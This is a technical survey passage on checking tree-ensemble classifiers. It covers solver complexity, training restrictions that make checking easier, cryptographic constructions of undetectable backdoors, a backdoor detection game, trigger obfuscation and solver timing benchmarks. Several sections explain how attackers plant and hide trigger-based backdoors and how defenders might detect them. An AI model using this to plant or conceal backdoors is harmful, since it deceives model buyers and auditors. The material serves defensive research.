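Each *g*ⱼ is a step function of a single feature. To find the lowest score that *k* changes can produce, a program calculates the most that changing each feature could reduce its term, sorts these reductions and applies the *k* largest. If the thresholds are already sorted, this takes on the order of *T* + *d* log *d* steps for *T* trees and *d* features. In the example with 784 pixels, the program sorts 784 numbers instead of making 10^13 predictions.

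The same idea solves the search for an unknown rule. Suppose label 1 requires a positive score and the four features of an ensemble can contribute these amounts:

| Feature | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| *b* | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| *c* | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| *d* | −3 | 1 | 4 |

If a rule fixes nothing, the score can fall to −7. Fixing one feature where its contribution is highest raises this minimum by the difference in the last column. Fixing *a* alone raises it to −2, which is not enough, but fixing both *a* and *d* raises it to 2. The shortest rule for label 1 therefore has two conditions, and a program can find it by sorting the last column.

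An attacker can still plant a trigger in such a model, but it is hard to disguise. Two trees can create a spike in *g*ⱼ around the planted value, one raising the score at the lower edge and the other lowering it again at the upper edge. To force the label on every input, the spikes for a three-pixel trigger must together outweigh the largest combined contribution that the other pixels can make against that label. At least one spike must therefore be large enough to see in a plot of the 784 step functions, and it pushes the score towards the attacker's label even when the other two trigger pixels are absent.

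Some questions about one-split trees are still hard. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives an exact method for finding the worst attack when each feature may move by up to a fixed margin, since the worst move for one feature does not depend on the others. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete if the limit applies instead to the total movement across all features. The attacker must then choose the changes that reduce the score most without exceeding the total limit, which is the knapsack problem.

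It can also be hard to prove that a feature never matters. Suppose a model gives label 1 when its score is at least 14. Three features can add 3, 5 and 9 to the score, and a fourth can add 1. The fourth feature changes the label only if the others add up to exactly 13. They cannot do so here, but with hundreds of features there may be too many sums to try. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove that deciding whether a feature never matters is coNP-complete for additive models, whose score is a sum of one-feature terms. They also prove that finding the shortest sufficient reason takes polynomial time when each feature has a constant number of possible values.

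They classify explainable boosting machines, additive models with a boosted ensemble for each feature, as hard to explain when features are continuous. That hardness seems not to apply when the trees compare each feature with written-out thresholds, because the thresholds divide the feature's range into a short list of intervals and a program can try each one, as it can for one-split trees.

The main drawback of additive models is that they cannot represent some cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, if a high dose is dangerous only for patients with poor kidney function, a sum of separate terms for dose and kidney function may fit badly.

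### Training an ensemble for easy checking

A less drastic restriction allows deeper trees but limits how they interact. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls an ensemble "large-spread" if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2*k* apart, where *k* is now the largest change an attacker can make.

Suppose three trees test the same feature at thresholds 10, 12 and 17, and an attacker can change the feature's value by up to 2. If the value is 11, the attacker can make the first tree err by pushing it below 10, or the second by pushing it above 12, but not both. A program that checked each tree separately would count two successful attacks where only one is possible at a time. This conflict cannot arise between the second and third trees, because their thresholds are more than 4 apart and no value is within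 2 of both.

When the thresholds are far enough apart, attacks on different trees use different features and can be added together. The program finds the smallest change that alters each tree's prediction, sorts these changes by size and checks whether enough of them fit within the attacker's limit to change the majority vote. This takes on the order of *N* + *m* log *m* steps for *m* trees with *N* nodes in total. In one test, it checked a whole set of digit images in 129 seconds, compared with 14,448 seconds for a general verifier on an ordinary forest.

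Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, and in the datasets Calzavara and colleagues tried, any two trees from an ordinary forest violated the large-spread condition. Their training program therefore picks the trees with the fewest conflicts and moves the conflicting thresholds apart. It can also divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each group.

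It is easy to check whether small changes to a known input alter these forests' predictions, but that is not enough to find a backdoor. The largest change tested on digit images was 0.015 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, whereas a trigger may turn a black pixel white.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from voting forests to boosted trees. It also tests the approach against attackers who can set a limited number of features to any value, a case the earlier method already covered in theory. Such an attacker can cross several of a feature's thresholds at once, however far apart they are, so the large-spread condition then requires that no two trees test the same feature. The training program enforces this by preventing each new tree from using features that earlier trees have used.

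The table shows accuracy on test data. The first two numeric columns are for forests of 101 trees at the largest margin tested, and the last two are for boosted trees.

| Task | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest | Ordinary boosted trees | Boosted trees with no shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| T-shirts and dresses | 96% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Spam web pages | 94% | 85% | 99% | 96% |
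| Malware | 98% | 88% | not tested | not tested |

The loss in accuracy ranges from nothing to ten percentage points. Even a three-point loss can be large, since on the spam data it means four times as many errors. All four tasks have only two labels, and the image tasks are easy, so the loss could be larger on other tasks.

On the digit images, the boosted trees with no shared features were also much more robust than ordinary boosted trees. They classified 96% of the images correctly no matter how three pixels were changed, compared with at most 65% for ordinary boosted trees. On the clothing images, the two kinds of model were about equally robust, at 85% and 86%.

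Calzavara and colleagues state that checking these boosted ensembles is still NP-hard when the limit is on how many features an attacker can change. Their proof does not establish this, because it turns each whole number *s* in a subset-sum problem into *s* separate features. A 20-digit number would become about 10^20 features, so the translation does not take polynomial time. Their own algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. It goes through the trees one by one and records the most damage an attacker can do with each number of changes, which never needs to exceed the number of features.

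### Why unshared features expose short rules

Calzavara and colleagues study only changes to known inputs and leave properties that must hold for all inputs to future work. Extending the analysis to all inputs is easy when the trees share no features. To check a rule, a program removes the branches that contradict the rule's conditions, finds the lowest value among the remaining leaves of each tree and adds up these values. Because no two trees use the same feature, some input reaches all of those leaves at once. Checking a rule therefore takes one pass through the ensemble.

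A forest with equal votes and two labels has no short rules if its trees share no features and each can give either label. Suppose there are 101 such trees. A rule with 50 conditions leaves at least 51 trees unconstrained, and some input that satisfies the rule makes all of them vote against its label. Every rule therefore needs at least 51 conditions. For the same reason, the shortest rules in the three-tree ensemble with features *a*, *b* and *c* have two conditions.

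Boosted trees do not have this protection, because one tree can have a leaf value large enough to outweigh all the others. But a user can find such a rule quickly. A program works out the highest score that one, two or three conditions can guarantee in each tree, then finds the best way to divide three conditions among the trees. A tree with 32 leaves tests at most 31 features, which form 4,495 sets of three. Twenty-five such trees that share no features could use nearly all of the 784 pixels and would have about 112,000 of these sets, compared with 80 million for an ensemble whose trees share features freely.

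### What a buyer or auditor can demand

A buyer who orders a model can require it to meet one of these restrictions. With white-box access, the buyer can easily check compliance by counting the trees, confirming that each makes only one test, or checking that no two trees share a feature. An attacker who used Huang and colleagues' editing method would have to put the same few trigger features into more than half of the trees, which would break a ban on shared features.

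This approach protects the buyer better than requesting an ordinary model and promising to inspect it later. If the seller can choose any ensemble, the buyer may receive one that no available solver can analyse. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls this strategy "verifiability by design" and gives examples from neural networks, including networks made only of logic gates, which are better suited to SAT solvers. Ordinary training choices may also matter. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that boosted ensembles seemed easier to verify than random forests.

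The buyer still has to check the model, because restricting its form does not ensure that its rules are acceptable. Kumar tried to correct the earthquake model by requiring its predictions to move in only one direction as certain measurements increased. The retrained model satisfied one of four physical specifications but still violated the other three. Kumar recommends checking a model, using the solver's counterexamples to decide what to fix, and checking it again. If the model is easy to check, this cycle can cover every short rule, including ones nobody thought to specify.

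## Cryptographic proofs about hiding and detecting backdoors

If a buyer accepts any kind of forest, a dishonest seller will want one whose backdoor no inspection can uncover. The NP-completeness results do not provide one, because they concern only the worst case. The hard forests may be rare, and the seller may have no way of finding them. For example, the problem could be NP-complete even if a solver needed centuries for one forest in a million and a second for each of the others. The buyer would then almost certainly find the backdoor.

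Cryptographers require a much stronger condition, called average-case hardness. The seller must have an efficient procedure that produces a new hard instance each time, together with the secret that unlocks it, and every efficient defender must fail on nearly all of these instances.

To define hiding precisely, let *P*ₙ be the distribution of honestly trained models and *Q*ₙ the distribution of backdoored ones. The number *n* is a security parameter, which the seller can raise to make the secret harder to find. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test *A*, the difference

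$$\Big|\Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\Big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and every other inverse polynomial. If a test raises the alarm for 70% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones, the difference is 0.5 and the seller has failed. Even a difference that stayed at one percentage point as *n* grew would be too large.

As far as theorists know, P could differ from NP even if no problem were hard in this sense, so cryptographic proofs start from stronger assumptions. The most common is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert for more than a negligible share of random inputs.

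### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns the classifier but keeps a secret key, with which it can change any application slightly and reverse the decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from one that the company trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings:

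| Model | What the bank can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | The full model and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The full model and training data | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard on average |

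The result for any classifier uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If an input contains a valid signature of its own contents, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Someone who sees many of these inputs still cannot make a new one, because each input needs its own signature.

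This construction works for forests, but it attaches a signature checker to the forest. A bank with white-box access would see the checker and know something was wrong, although it could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The other two results hold even against white-box access. A model based on random Fourier features passes each input through many randomly chosen cosine waves and trains only the weights that combine them. The company follows the training algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the altered numbers from random ones unless someone can solve the lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points. Here average-case hardness follows from worst-case hardness, because an algorithm that detected typical backdoors could also solve the hardest lattice instances.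 However, the company's key is a fixed shift that it adds to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the shift can copy the key.

A planted rule in a forest requires features to have particular values. Neither kind of trigger is a rule in this sense, because a signature depends on the rest of the input and a shift changes features relative to their current values.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that does not require detection. The user runs the model on several noisy copies of an input and averages the outputs. This blocks any backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise, if the true relationship between inputs and outputs is smooth enough. The proof does not depend on the model's structure, so it also applies to a forest that outputs a score within fixed limits. But a trigger that turns black pixels white is a large change, and enough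 noise to mask it could make the image unrecognisable.

### Testing an implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second kind of backdoor with ordinary scientific software. In their main experiment, the backdoored model was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The secret key reversed about 87% of predictions, and more than 99% after they adjusted a setting. A random shift instead of the key reversed about 49%, so these models were already sensitive to such shifts and the key mainly made the reversals reliable.

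Six statistical tests, three on the model's parameters and three on its behaviour, failed to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models to check whether the tests could detect a real difference, and again found none. This result shows that the tests do not readily raise false alarms, but it is little evidence that they can detect real differences. Running them on a deliberately clumsy backdoor would have been a better check.

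The experiments used at most 128 features, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the lattice assumption is meaningful at that size. Hardness concerns what happens as the parameters grow, just as factoring is hard in general although small numbers are easy to factor. The case for undetectability therefore still rests on the proof and its assumption.

### The detection game

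A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as a monitor can catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from some class, such as decision trees of limited size.
2. A trigger *x*\* is drawn at random from *D*.
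3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from *D*. A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired probability below 1 when ε is small enough.

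The trigger must be random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell from the functions which was which. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so defending is easier in the game than in practice.

A defender with no limit on computing time can win by training many new copies of the function they received, each on a small sample of inputs labelled by that function. If ε is one in a million, the proof uses about 200,000 examples per copy, and the chance that any of them is an altered input is at most one in five. Each copy therefore usually resembles the original function, even if the defender received the altered one. The defender flags the incoming input if most of the copies disagree with the received function's answer.

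The best possible probability of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(v\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where *v* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and Θ hides constant factors. If the attacker may alter much more than 1/*v* of the inputs, the defender can do no better than guess.

The same strategy takes polynomial time if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, one that produces an accurate copy of a function from random examples drawn from any distribution. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse does not always hold. Their example is a class of random functions that are impossible to learn but differ from one another so much that the attacker cannot make any permissible change.

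For polynomial-size circuits, which can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length, the attacker wins. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that a program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour was scrambled. The attacker takes a circuit whose 0-or-1 answers look random, reverses its answer on the trigger and scrambles the result. Since every answer looks random, the defender cannot tell that the answer on the trigger is wrong.

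### Why depth gives a trigger away in one tree

Polynomial-size decision trees are efficiently defendable when features are 0 or 1 and all inputs are equally likely. The defender only needs to follow the input down the tree, count the different features tested on its path, and flag the input if the count is too high.

The proof starts from the fact that a path testing *k* different features receives a fraction 2^−*k* of all inputs. Suppose the tree has at most *s* leaves, and call a leaf rare if it receives at most a fraction δ/*s* of the inputs. There are at most *s* rare leaves, so a random input reaches one with probability at most δ.

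Now consider the inputs that reach the same leaf as the trigger in the original tree and also in the altered tree. Each tree gives all of these inputs a single label, and the two labels differ on the trigger, so the trees disagree on all of them. If the trigger's path tests *j* features in the original tree and *k* in the altered one, these inputs have at most *j* + *k* features fixed. They make up at least 2^−(*j*+*k*) of all inputs, and the attacker may alter only a share ε, so

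$$2^{-(j+k)}\le\varepsilon$$

Because the trigger is random, it probably reaches a common leaf in the original tree, which makes *j* small. The altered tree must then have a large *k*.

For example, if trees have at most 1,000 leaves and δ is 1%, a leaf is rare when it receives at most one input in 100,000, which means its path tests at least 17 features. If ε is below 10^−10, *j* + *k* is at least 34. With probability at least 99%, the trigger's path tests at most 16 features in the original tree, and therefore at least 18 in the altered tree. A defender who flags every path that tests 17 or more features will miss the trigger at most 1% of the time and flag at most 1% of random clean inputs.

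ε is too small to allow the short rules planted in the experiments. A rule with three conditions on binary features covers an eighth of all inputs, so planting it would usually change the model's output on far more than one in ten billion inputs.

The proof also requires the features to be independent. Suppose two features *a* and *b* are almost always equal, the original tree outputs *a*, and the altered tree outputs *b*. The trees almost always agree, but they differ when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Each tree's path tests only one feature, so counting features would not expose that trigger. A random draw in the game would rarely produce it, but an attacker who could choose the trigger might well use it.

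### From one tree to a forest

Christiano and colleagues do not cover tree ensembles, but they suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that are constant on separate regions of the input space, which include ensembles. Their proof extends to a fixed number of trees, because merging them gives a single tree of polynomial size. For example, two trees with 30 leaves each merge into one tree with at most 900 leaves, and the defender can count the different features along the joint path without building the merged tree.

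With many trees, the guarantee becomes meaningless. In the earlier example, with up to 5 × 10^147 joint paths, a defender who sets δ to 1% would flag only paths that test at least 498 features, and the proof would hold only for ε below about 4 × 10^−300. Images with 784 black-or-white pixels allow only about 10^236 possible inputs, so an attacker within that limit could not alter even one.

The defence based on learning extends further, at least for forests that decide by an odd number of equal votes. It uses parity functions, which report whether an odd number of the features in a given set equal 1. A tree with *m* leaves is a weighted sum of parity functions, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most *m*. For *K* such trees, the combined vote is a weighted sum with total absolute weight at most *Km*. The winning label always leads by at least one vote, so for any weighting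 of the inputs, some parity function agrees with the forest more often than it disagrees, by a margin of at least 1/(*Km*).

Jeffrey Jackson's harmonic sieve, an algorithm from the 1990s, can find such parity functions by querying the forest and then combine them into an accurate copy. It runs in polynomial time if all inputs are equally likely. Each query on its own is a random input, so the queries probably miss the altered inputs if ε is small enough. The defender can then compare the copy's answer with the forest's, as before.

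Voting forests of polynomial size are therefore efficiently defendable under the same assumptions about inputs as single trees, but the method is impractical. For 101 trees with 30 leaves each, the guaranteed margin is 1 in 3,030, and the number of parity functions to combine grows roughly with the square of 3,030, about nine million. The method also assumes independent features, which real data rarely have. The path scores used in the planted-rule trial avoid that assumption by comparing inputs with training data, but they lack a comparable proof.

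### Hiding a pattern by design

Attackers could also hide the rule by replacing the readable tests with scrambled code. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and it works best for programs that almost never accept an input. *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions*, by Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, calls a family of programs evasive if a program drawn at random from it has only a negligible chance of accepting any given input. The paper's example is a software patch that blocks a few dangerous inputs. Anyone able to read the patch could learn those inputs and attack computers that had not yet installed it.

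An obfuscator is "input-hiding" if nobody given the scrambled code of a randomly chosen program can efficiently find an input that the program accepts. The random choice matters here too, since Barak and colleagues prove that for some evasive families, no obfuscator can meet a standard definition of security in the worst case, meaning for every program in the family.

The simplest decision tree that rarely accepts has one long path to an accepting leaf. It checks a conjunction, the same form as a planted rule's condition. *Obfuscating Conjunctions under Entropic Ring LWE* (Brakerski, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to obfuscate conjunctions of binary features. Under an assumption related to lattice problems, the obfuscated program reveals essentially nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it.

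Their proof requires the pattern to be hard to guess even for someone who knows which features it fixes. A three-pixel trigger with 50 possible brightness levels per pixel would not qualify, because it has only 125,000 combinations. *A Simple Obfuscation Scheme for Pattern-Matching with Wildcards* (Bishop, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler and more efficient method for suitably random patterns. The paper proves that an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of finding a matching input if the attacker treats the underlying algebraic group as a black box.

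These methods produce programs made of algebraic objects instead of trees with thresholds. A user who found such a program attached to a forest would know that a trigger exists but not what it is. In a readable tree, the user could find the pattern by following the path to the accepting leaf.

### What a proof for readable forests would need

A cryptographically hidden rule in a readable forest would have to be long. If the number of conditions is fixed, a defender can efficiently list every possible rule of that length and test each on random inputs that satisfy it. The rules that pass will include the planted one, perhaps alongside learned rules and a few with rare exceptions. Cryptographers often aim for secrets that take about 2^128 guesses to find. With 50 distinguishable values per feature, a trigger would need 23 features to reach that number if the defender already knew which features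 to try. The two- and three-feature rules that Huang and colleagues planted are far too short to be hidden this way.

The defender must also lack a good supply of triggered inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples cannot hide it from a defender with as many labelled examples. The defender can run the attacker's training procedure and learn the same trigger condition. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of model.

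The proof does not cover editing, which writes the rule directly into the trees. But triggered inputs expose an edited rule too, because the features it restricts stay within narrow ranges while the others vary. A defender can estimate the rule as the smallest box that contains all the triggered examples.

Without such examples, even a readable ensemble can hide a trigger. Suppose someone applies a one-way function to a random secret and publishes the result. A 3-SAT formula can express "this input produces the published result", and the construction of Kantchelian and colleagues turns that formula into an ensemble of small trees that gives label 1 only to inputs that satisfy it. The person who chose the secret knows such an input. Anyone else who found one, or extracted any rule for label 1, would have inverted the one-way function.

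That ensemble is useless as a classifier because it gives label 0 to almost every input. Adding its trees to an accurate ensemble would not help, because the large penalty for a false clause would usually outweigh the accurate ensemble's answer. The trees would also look nothing like those produced by ordinary training, so a user could easily detect that something was wrong without being able to recover the trigger.

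A proof that a backdoor is hidden in a forest people might use would need an efficient procedure that produces an accurate forest and its trigger. It would also need to show that any efficient test for distinguishing these forests from honestly trained ones could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard on average. None of the works discussed here gives such a proof.

Goldwasser and colleagues' method is difficult to transfer to tree ensembles because it hides the secret in random numbers that remain in the finished model. Random-forest training normally uses randomness to choose examples and features, then calculates the thresholds from the data, which leaves less room for a secret. Extremely randomised trees, a variant that draws candidate thresholds at random, might leave more room.

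## Measured running times of solvers on trained ensembles

Worst-case proofs do not settle how long a solver needs for a forest trained on real data, so researchers have timed solvers on such forests, with up to 1,000 trees. A running time means little unless we know whether the solver had to find an input with a given label, check a stated rule or find an unknown rule. Most benchmarks cover only the first two tasks.

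### A four-leaf tree as a linear program

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate their MILP encoding with one tree that has two features and four leaves:

| Leaf | Reached when | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₀ < 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ *x*₀ < 2 | 1 |
| 3 | *x*₀ ≥ 2 and *x*₁ < 1 | −1 |
| 4 | *x*₀ ≥ 2 and *x*₁ ≥ 1 | 2 |

The drawing's caption gives leaf 3 the value 1, but the answer below is the same with either value. The input *x*₀ = 0, *x*₁ = 3 lands in leaf 1 and scores −2. The solver has to raise the score to at least zero by changing as few features as possible.

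The program has a variable for each test: *p*₀ is 1 if *x*₀ < 2, *p*₁ is 1 if *x*₀ < 1, and *p*₂ is 1 if *x*₁ < 1. The variables *l*₁ to *l*₄ mark the active leaf. The whole problem is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & 1-p_1+p_2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1\le p_0\\
& l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1\\
& l_1+l_2=p_0=1-(l_3+l_4)\\
& l_1\le p_1\le 1-l_2\\
& l_3\le p_2\le 1-l_4\\
& -2l_1+l_2-l_3+2l_4\ge 0
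\end{aligned}$$

The objective counts changed features, since *x*₀ must change if *p*₁ becomes 0 and *x*₁ must change if *p*₂ becomes 1. The first constraint orders the thresholds, the second allows one active leaf, and the next three tie that leaf to the tests on its path. The last requires the new score. In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf constraints, but the trees share the test variables and the score adds up all their leaves.

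Only the test variables need to be declared as integers. Once they are all 0 or 1, the constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 too, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

A MILP solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, because linear programs that allow fractions are much easier to solve. Here the best fractional solution has *p*₀ = *p*₁ = 5/7 and an objective value of 2/7. No real input has these values, but the true minimum must be at least 2/7. The solver then splits the problem on *p*₁. If *p*₁ is 1, the input stays in leaf 1 and cannot reach the required score. If *p*₁ is 0, the objective value is at least 1, and moving *x*₀ to 1 achieves it, so the search ends after one split. With thousands of tests, the fractional solutions can stay far below the true minimum for a long time, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

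The same constraints can check a given rule, but they cannot express the search for an unknown one, which is an exists-forall question.

### The same tree as a formula and as a graph

An SMT solver can take the tree almost as it stands. Kumar writes each test as an if-then-else term and nests the terms:

$$\mathrm{If}\big(x_0<2,\;\mathrm{If}(x_0<1,\,-2,\,1),\;\mathrm{If}(x_1<1,\,-1,\,2)\big)$$

The ensemble's score is the sum of one such expression per tree, plus a constant. The earthquake model described earlier has 100 trees of depth 5, and its sum has 2,380 leaves but only four features. The solver tries truth values for the tests and checks whether any feature values fit them. When a combination fails, the solver records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail in the same way.

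Small mistakes in translating the ensemble into a formula can make the solver's answer worthless. Kumar warns that XGBoost stores the constant separately from the trees, so a program that reads only the trees will shift every score. XGBoost also rounds numbers to 32 bits, whereas the solver uses exact fractions, so an input very close to a threshold could go left in the model and right in the formula. Kumar rounded the formula's thresholds to match and ran every counterexample through the original model.

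The graph approach from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* connects leaves of different trees when one input can reach both. Suppose we add a second tree to the example, which gives 4 if *x*₀ < 1 and −1 otherwise. Of the eight pairs of leaves, four are compatible:

| Leaf in first tree | Leaf in second tree | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (−2) | *x*₀ < 1 (4) | 2 |
| 2 (1) | *x*₀ ≥ 1 (−1) | 0 |
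| 3 (−1) | *x*₀ ≥ 1 (−1) | −2 |
| 4 (2) | *x*₀ ≥ 1 (−1) | 1 |

The best leaves of the two trees add up to 6, but no input reaches both, and the true maximum is 2. A search can use this sum as an upper bound and lower it as it rules out incompatible combinations. Veritas, the program from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, searches a graph of the leaves by repeatedly picking compatible ones, using a heuristic to decide which to try first.

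### Searching near a known input

Kantchelian and colleagues timed their encoding on models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. For each of 100 test images, they used the commercial solver Gurobi to find the nearest image that the model labels differently. Gurobi found exact answers for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a forest with 80 trees of depth up to 22.

They then trained a hardened model. In every boosting round, they altered up to 28 pixels in each training image to mislead the current model, and added the results to the training data with the correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, the training had used more than 11 million altered images. The solver was still running on this model after a day on a six-core computer. Hardening may not be the only reason, because the new trees had depth 6 instead of 4 and so up to four times as many leaves.

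The solver was slow at finding the nearest altered image that fooled the hardened model and proving that no nearer one exists. A fast approximate method still found images that fooled the model, so the solver's slowness may not help a seller who wants to obstruct inspection. The approximate method changes one pixel at a time, always the one that moves the score most, and visits each node of a tree at most once per step.

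*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* gives more recent times for the same encoding, using the free solver SCIP on one processor core. The study trained eight kinds of ensemble on six datasets, with 48 hours for training, tuning and verifying each kind. For each test example, the solver checked whether a small change to any feature could alter the label. Checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending on the dataset and the model. On any one dataset, the slowest kind of model took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

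The study also measured how running time grows, using forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. It describes the growth with both the number of trees and their depth as exponential or a large power. One of its own results suggests that time can grow more slowly with the number of trees, since using a tenth of the trees made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. A tenfold speedup would mean linear growth, and a thousandfold speedup would mean cubic growth. However, this range of sizes is too narrow to distinguish cubic from exponential growth, and the difference would be enormous for a forest of 1,000 trees.

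Solvers took roughly a tenth as long on boosted ensembles as on forests. The study tuned each kind of model separately, so their sizes differed, and it does not separate the effect of size from that of how boosting places its splits.

### Reusing features across searches

A company checking a model usually has thousands of inputs to test. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues found that successful changes to different inputs tend to involve the same few features. In 10,000 searches on digit images and another 10,000 on spam web pages, fewer than a tenth of the features appeared in more than 5% of the successful changes.

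Their method first runs a few hundred searches and ranks the features by how often they change. It then fixes all but the top 5% at their current values and cuts away every branch the input can no longer reach. If a statistical test suggests that this misses too many successful changes, the method lets more features change, up to 40%. A change that works on the pruned trees also works on the full ensemble. If the search finds no change, one might still exist that needs a fixed feature, so the safe version then repeats the search on the full ensemble.

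The table shows the time for 10,000 searches with the exact MILP encoding, and how much faster the safe version was. The boosted models had 50 trees of depth 6 or less. The forests had trees of depth up to 10, and Cascioli and colleagues limited them to 25 trees because larger forests took too long. The last column gives the time for Veritas, which looks for any change within a set distance rather than the nearest one.

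| Dataset | Features | Boosted, MILP | Speed-up | Forest, MILP | Speed-up | Boosted, Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 54 | 9.9 min | 2.1× | 25.7 min | 3.7× | 5.3 s |
| Digits | 784 | 23.9 min | 5.1× | 36.6 min | 4.8× | 47.9 s |
| Spam pages | 254 | 24.2 min | 3.7× | 1.5 h | 5.7× | 18.8 s |
| Clothing | 784 | 1.5 h | 3.9× | 56.2 min | 4.3× | 43.6 s |
| Vehicles | 101 | 2.5 h | 3.4× | 3.8 h | 5.8× | 19.4 min |
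| Higgs (particle physics) | 33 | 3.3 h | 1.8× | 5.1 h | 1.4× | 20.4 s |

For the boosted digit model, the plain encoding took about 0.14 seconds per image, a short time for an NP-complete problem. Across all the models and both solvers, the safe version was on average about four times as fast as the plain search, and up to 20 times as fast. Skipping the second search raised the average speedup to nine times, but missed 7.5% of the changes that the full search found.

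The saving is less useful for finding a backdoor. If none of the first few hundred searches used the trigger's features, those features would probably be fixed, and only the slow full search could find the trigger. These searches also limit how far each feature may move, to between 4% and 30% of its range for the boosted models, so they cannot find a trigger that turns black pixels white.

### Whether a feature can change the label

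An ensemble is sensitive to a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature get different labels. A solver checking for sensitivity must consider all possible inputs, so it cannot start from a known input and prune everything far from it. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* that the problem is NP-complete even for a single feature and trees of depth 3.

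Their example is a two-tree model that recommends television shows. The input (6, 4, 14) scores 10.1 and (8, 4, 14) scores −9.9, so a small change in the first feature turns a confident yes into a confident no. They look for such flips and ignore those near the decision boundary. In their experiments, the predicted probability had to fall from at least 65% to at most 35%, which means the score had to fall from at least 0.62 to at most −0.62.

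The encoding contains two copies of the ensemble, one for each input. The copies share the test variables of every feature that must stay the same. All variables are 0 or 1, and "pseudo-Boolean" solvers specialise in weighted sums of such variables, which are the only arithmetic in a tree ensemble. The program scales the leaf values and rounds them to whole numbers, in a direction that never excludes a real flip. With the precision used, a reported pair can miss the required scores by about 0.1, which is small enough that its labels still differ.

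The table gives average times per feature, with a limit of one hour.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | Pseudo-Boolean (s) | Ordinary SMT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 11 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 57 |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 | 106 |
| Digits, hardened | 50 | 6 | 784 | 14.9 | over the limit |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16.5 | over the limit |
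| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 | over the limit |

Both columns show times for the same solver, Z3, so the improvement comes from how Ahmad and colleagues encoded the problem. A slow result may therefore be due to a poor encoding rather than to the ensemble. Even with the better encoding, Z3 reached the limit for some features of the Higgs model.

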